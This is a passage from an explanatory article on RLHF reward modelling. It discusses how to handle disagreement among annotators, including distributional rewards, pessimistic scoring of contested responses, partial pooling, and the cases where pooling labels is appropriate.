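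A developer can instead keep the full spread of labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to predict a probability distribution over scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly give each response its own average and spread. They tested this on Anthropic's dataset, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The response itself explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict even though the training data didn't identify it.

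The researchers then gave each response a score from near the bottom of its distribution. One version of the model ranked the unsafe response higher for 13% of the prompts designed to trick it, compared with 25% for an ordinary pooled model. This rule is designed to lower the scores of contested responses, which helps when the dispute is about harm, but it would also lower the score of a religious answer that many people want. Saravanan and colleagues found that an even split among annotators can also reflect indifference, which forced choices hide.

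Partial pooling can avoid the bias towards undecided annotators only if the developer pulls people's estimates towards the right average. In the 70/30 example, the average of people's own reward differences is −0.5, while the pooled fit gives +0.07. If each person's own estimate gets a weight of 0.1 and the pooled fit gets 0.9, the average is +0.01, which has the wrong sign. Weighting people by how precisely their choices reveal their preferences gives an even worse average, about +0.8, because the strength of a near-certain preference is hard to estimate.

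Partial pooling can improve training even when it corrects only how people use a rating scale. In a reinforcement learning test by Raj, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point, but the partially pooled reward did not. Fitting each annotator separately avoids pulling anyone towards the majority, but most annotators give too few labels for this.

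### When pooling is right

Pooling labels is appropriate when annotators are trying to report the same thing. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes one such case, in which annotators apply the designers' preferences rather than their own. Disagreement about whether a response follows the company's rules is then mostly noise. The same applies to questions of fact, although a developer may want to give experts more weight. If annotators are supposed to represent the public, treating their disagreement as noise defeats that purpose. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) cites a similar rule, which is to preserve disagreement in tasks that involve personal values.

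Pooling can also be justified on matters of taste. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that labels on subjective questions still contain noise, which averaging reduces. A pooled model probably loses little on everyday prompts like most of those in Community Alignment, where personal weights didn't improve predictions. Pooling is harder to defend on religion, where responses are more likely to divide people and a minority may care much more than the majority.

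Pooling is also safer for ranking models than for judging individual responses. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the crowdworkers and experts who labelled MultiPref. The two pools disagreed substantially about individual pairs of responses but ranked the six language models identically. The rankings matched partly because there were so few models. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking with a probability of 0.86.
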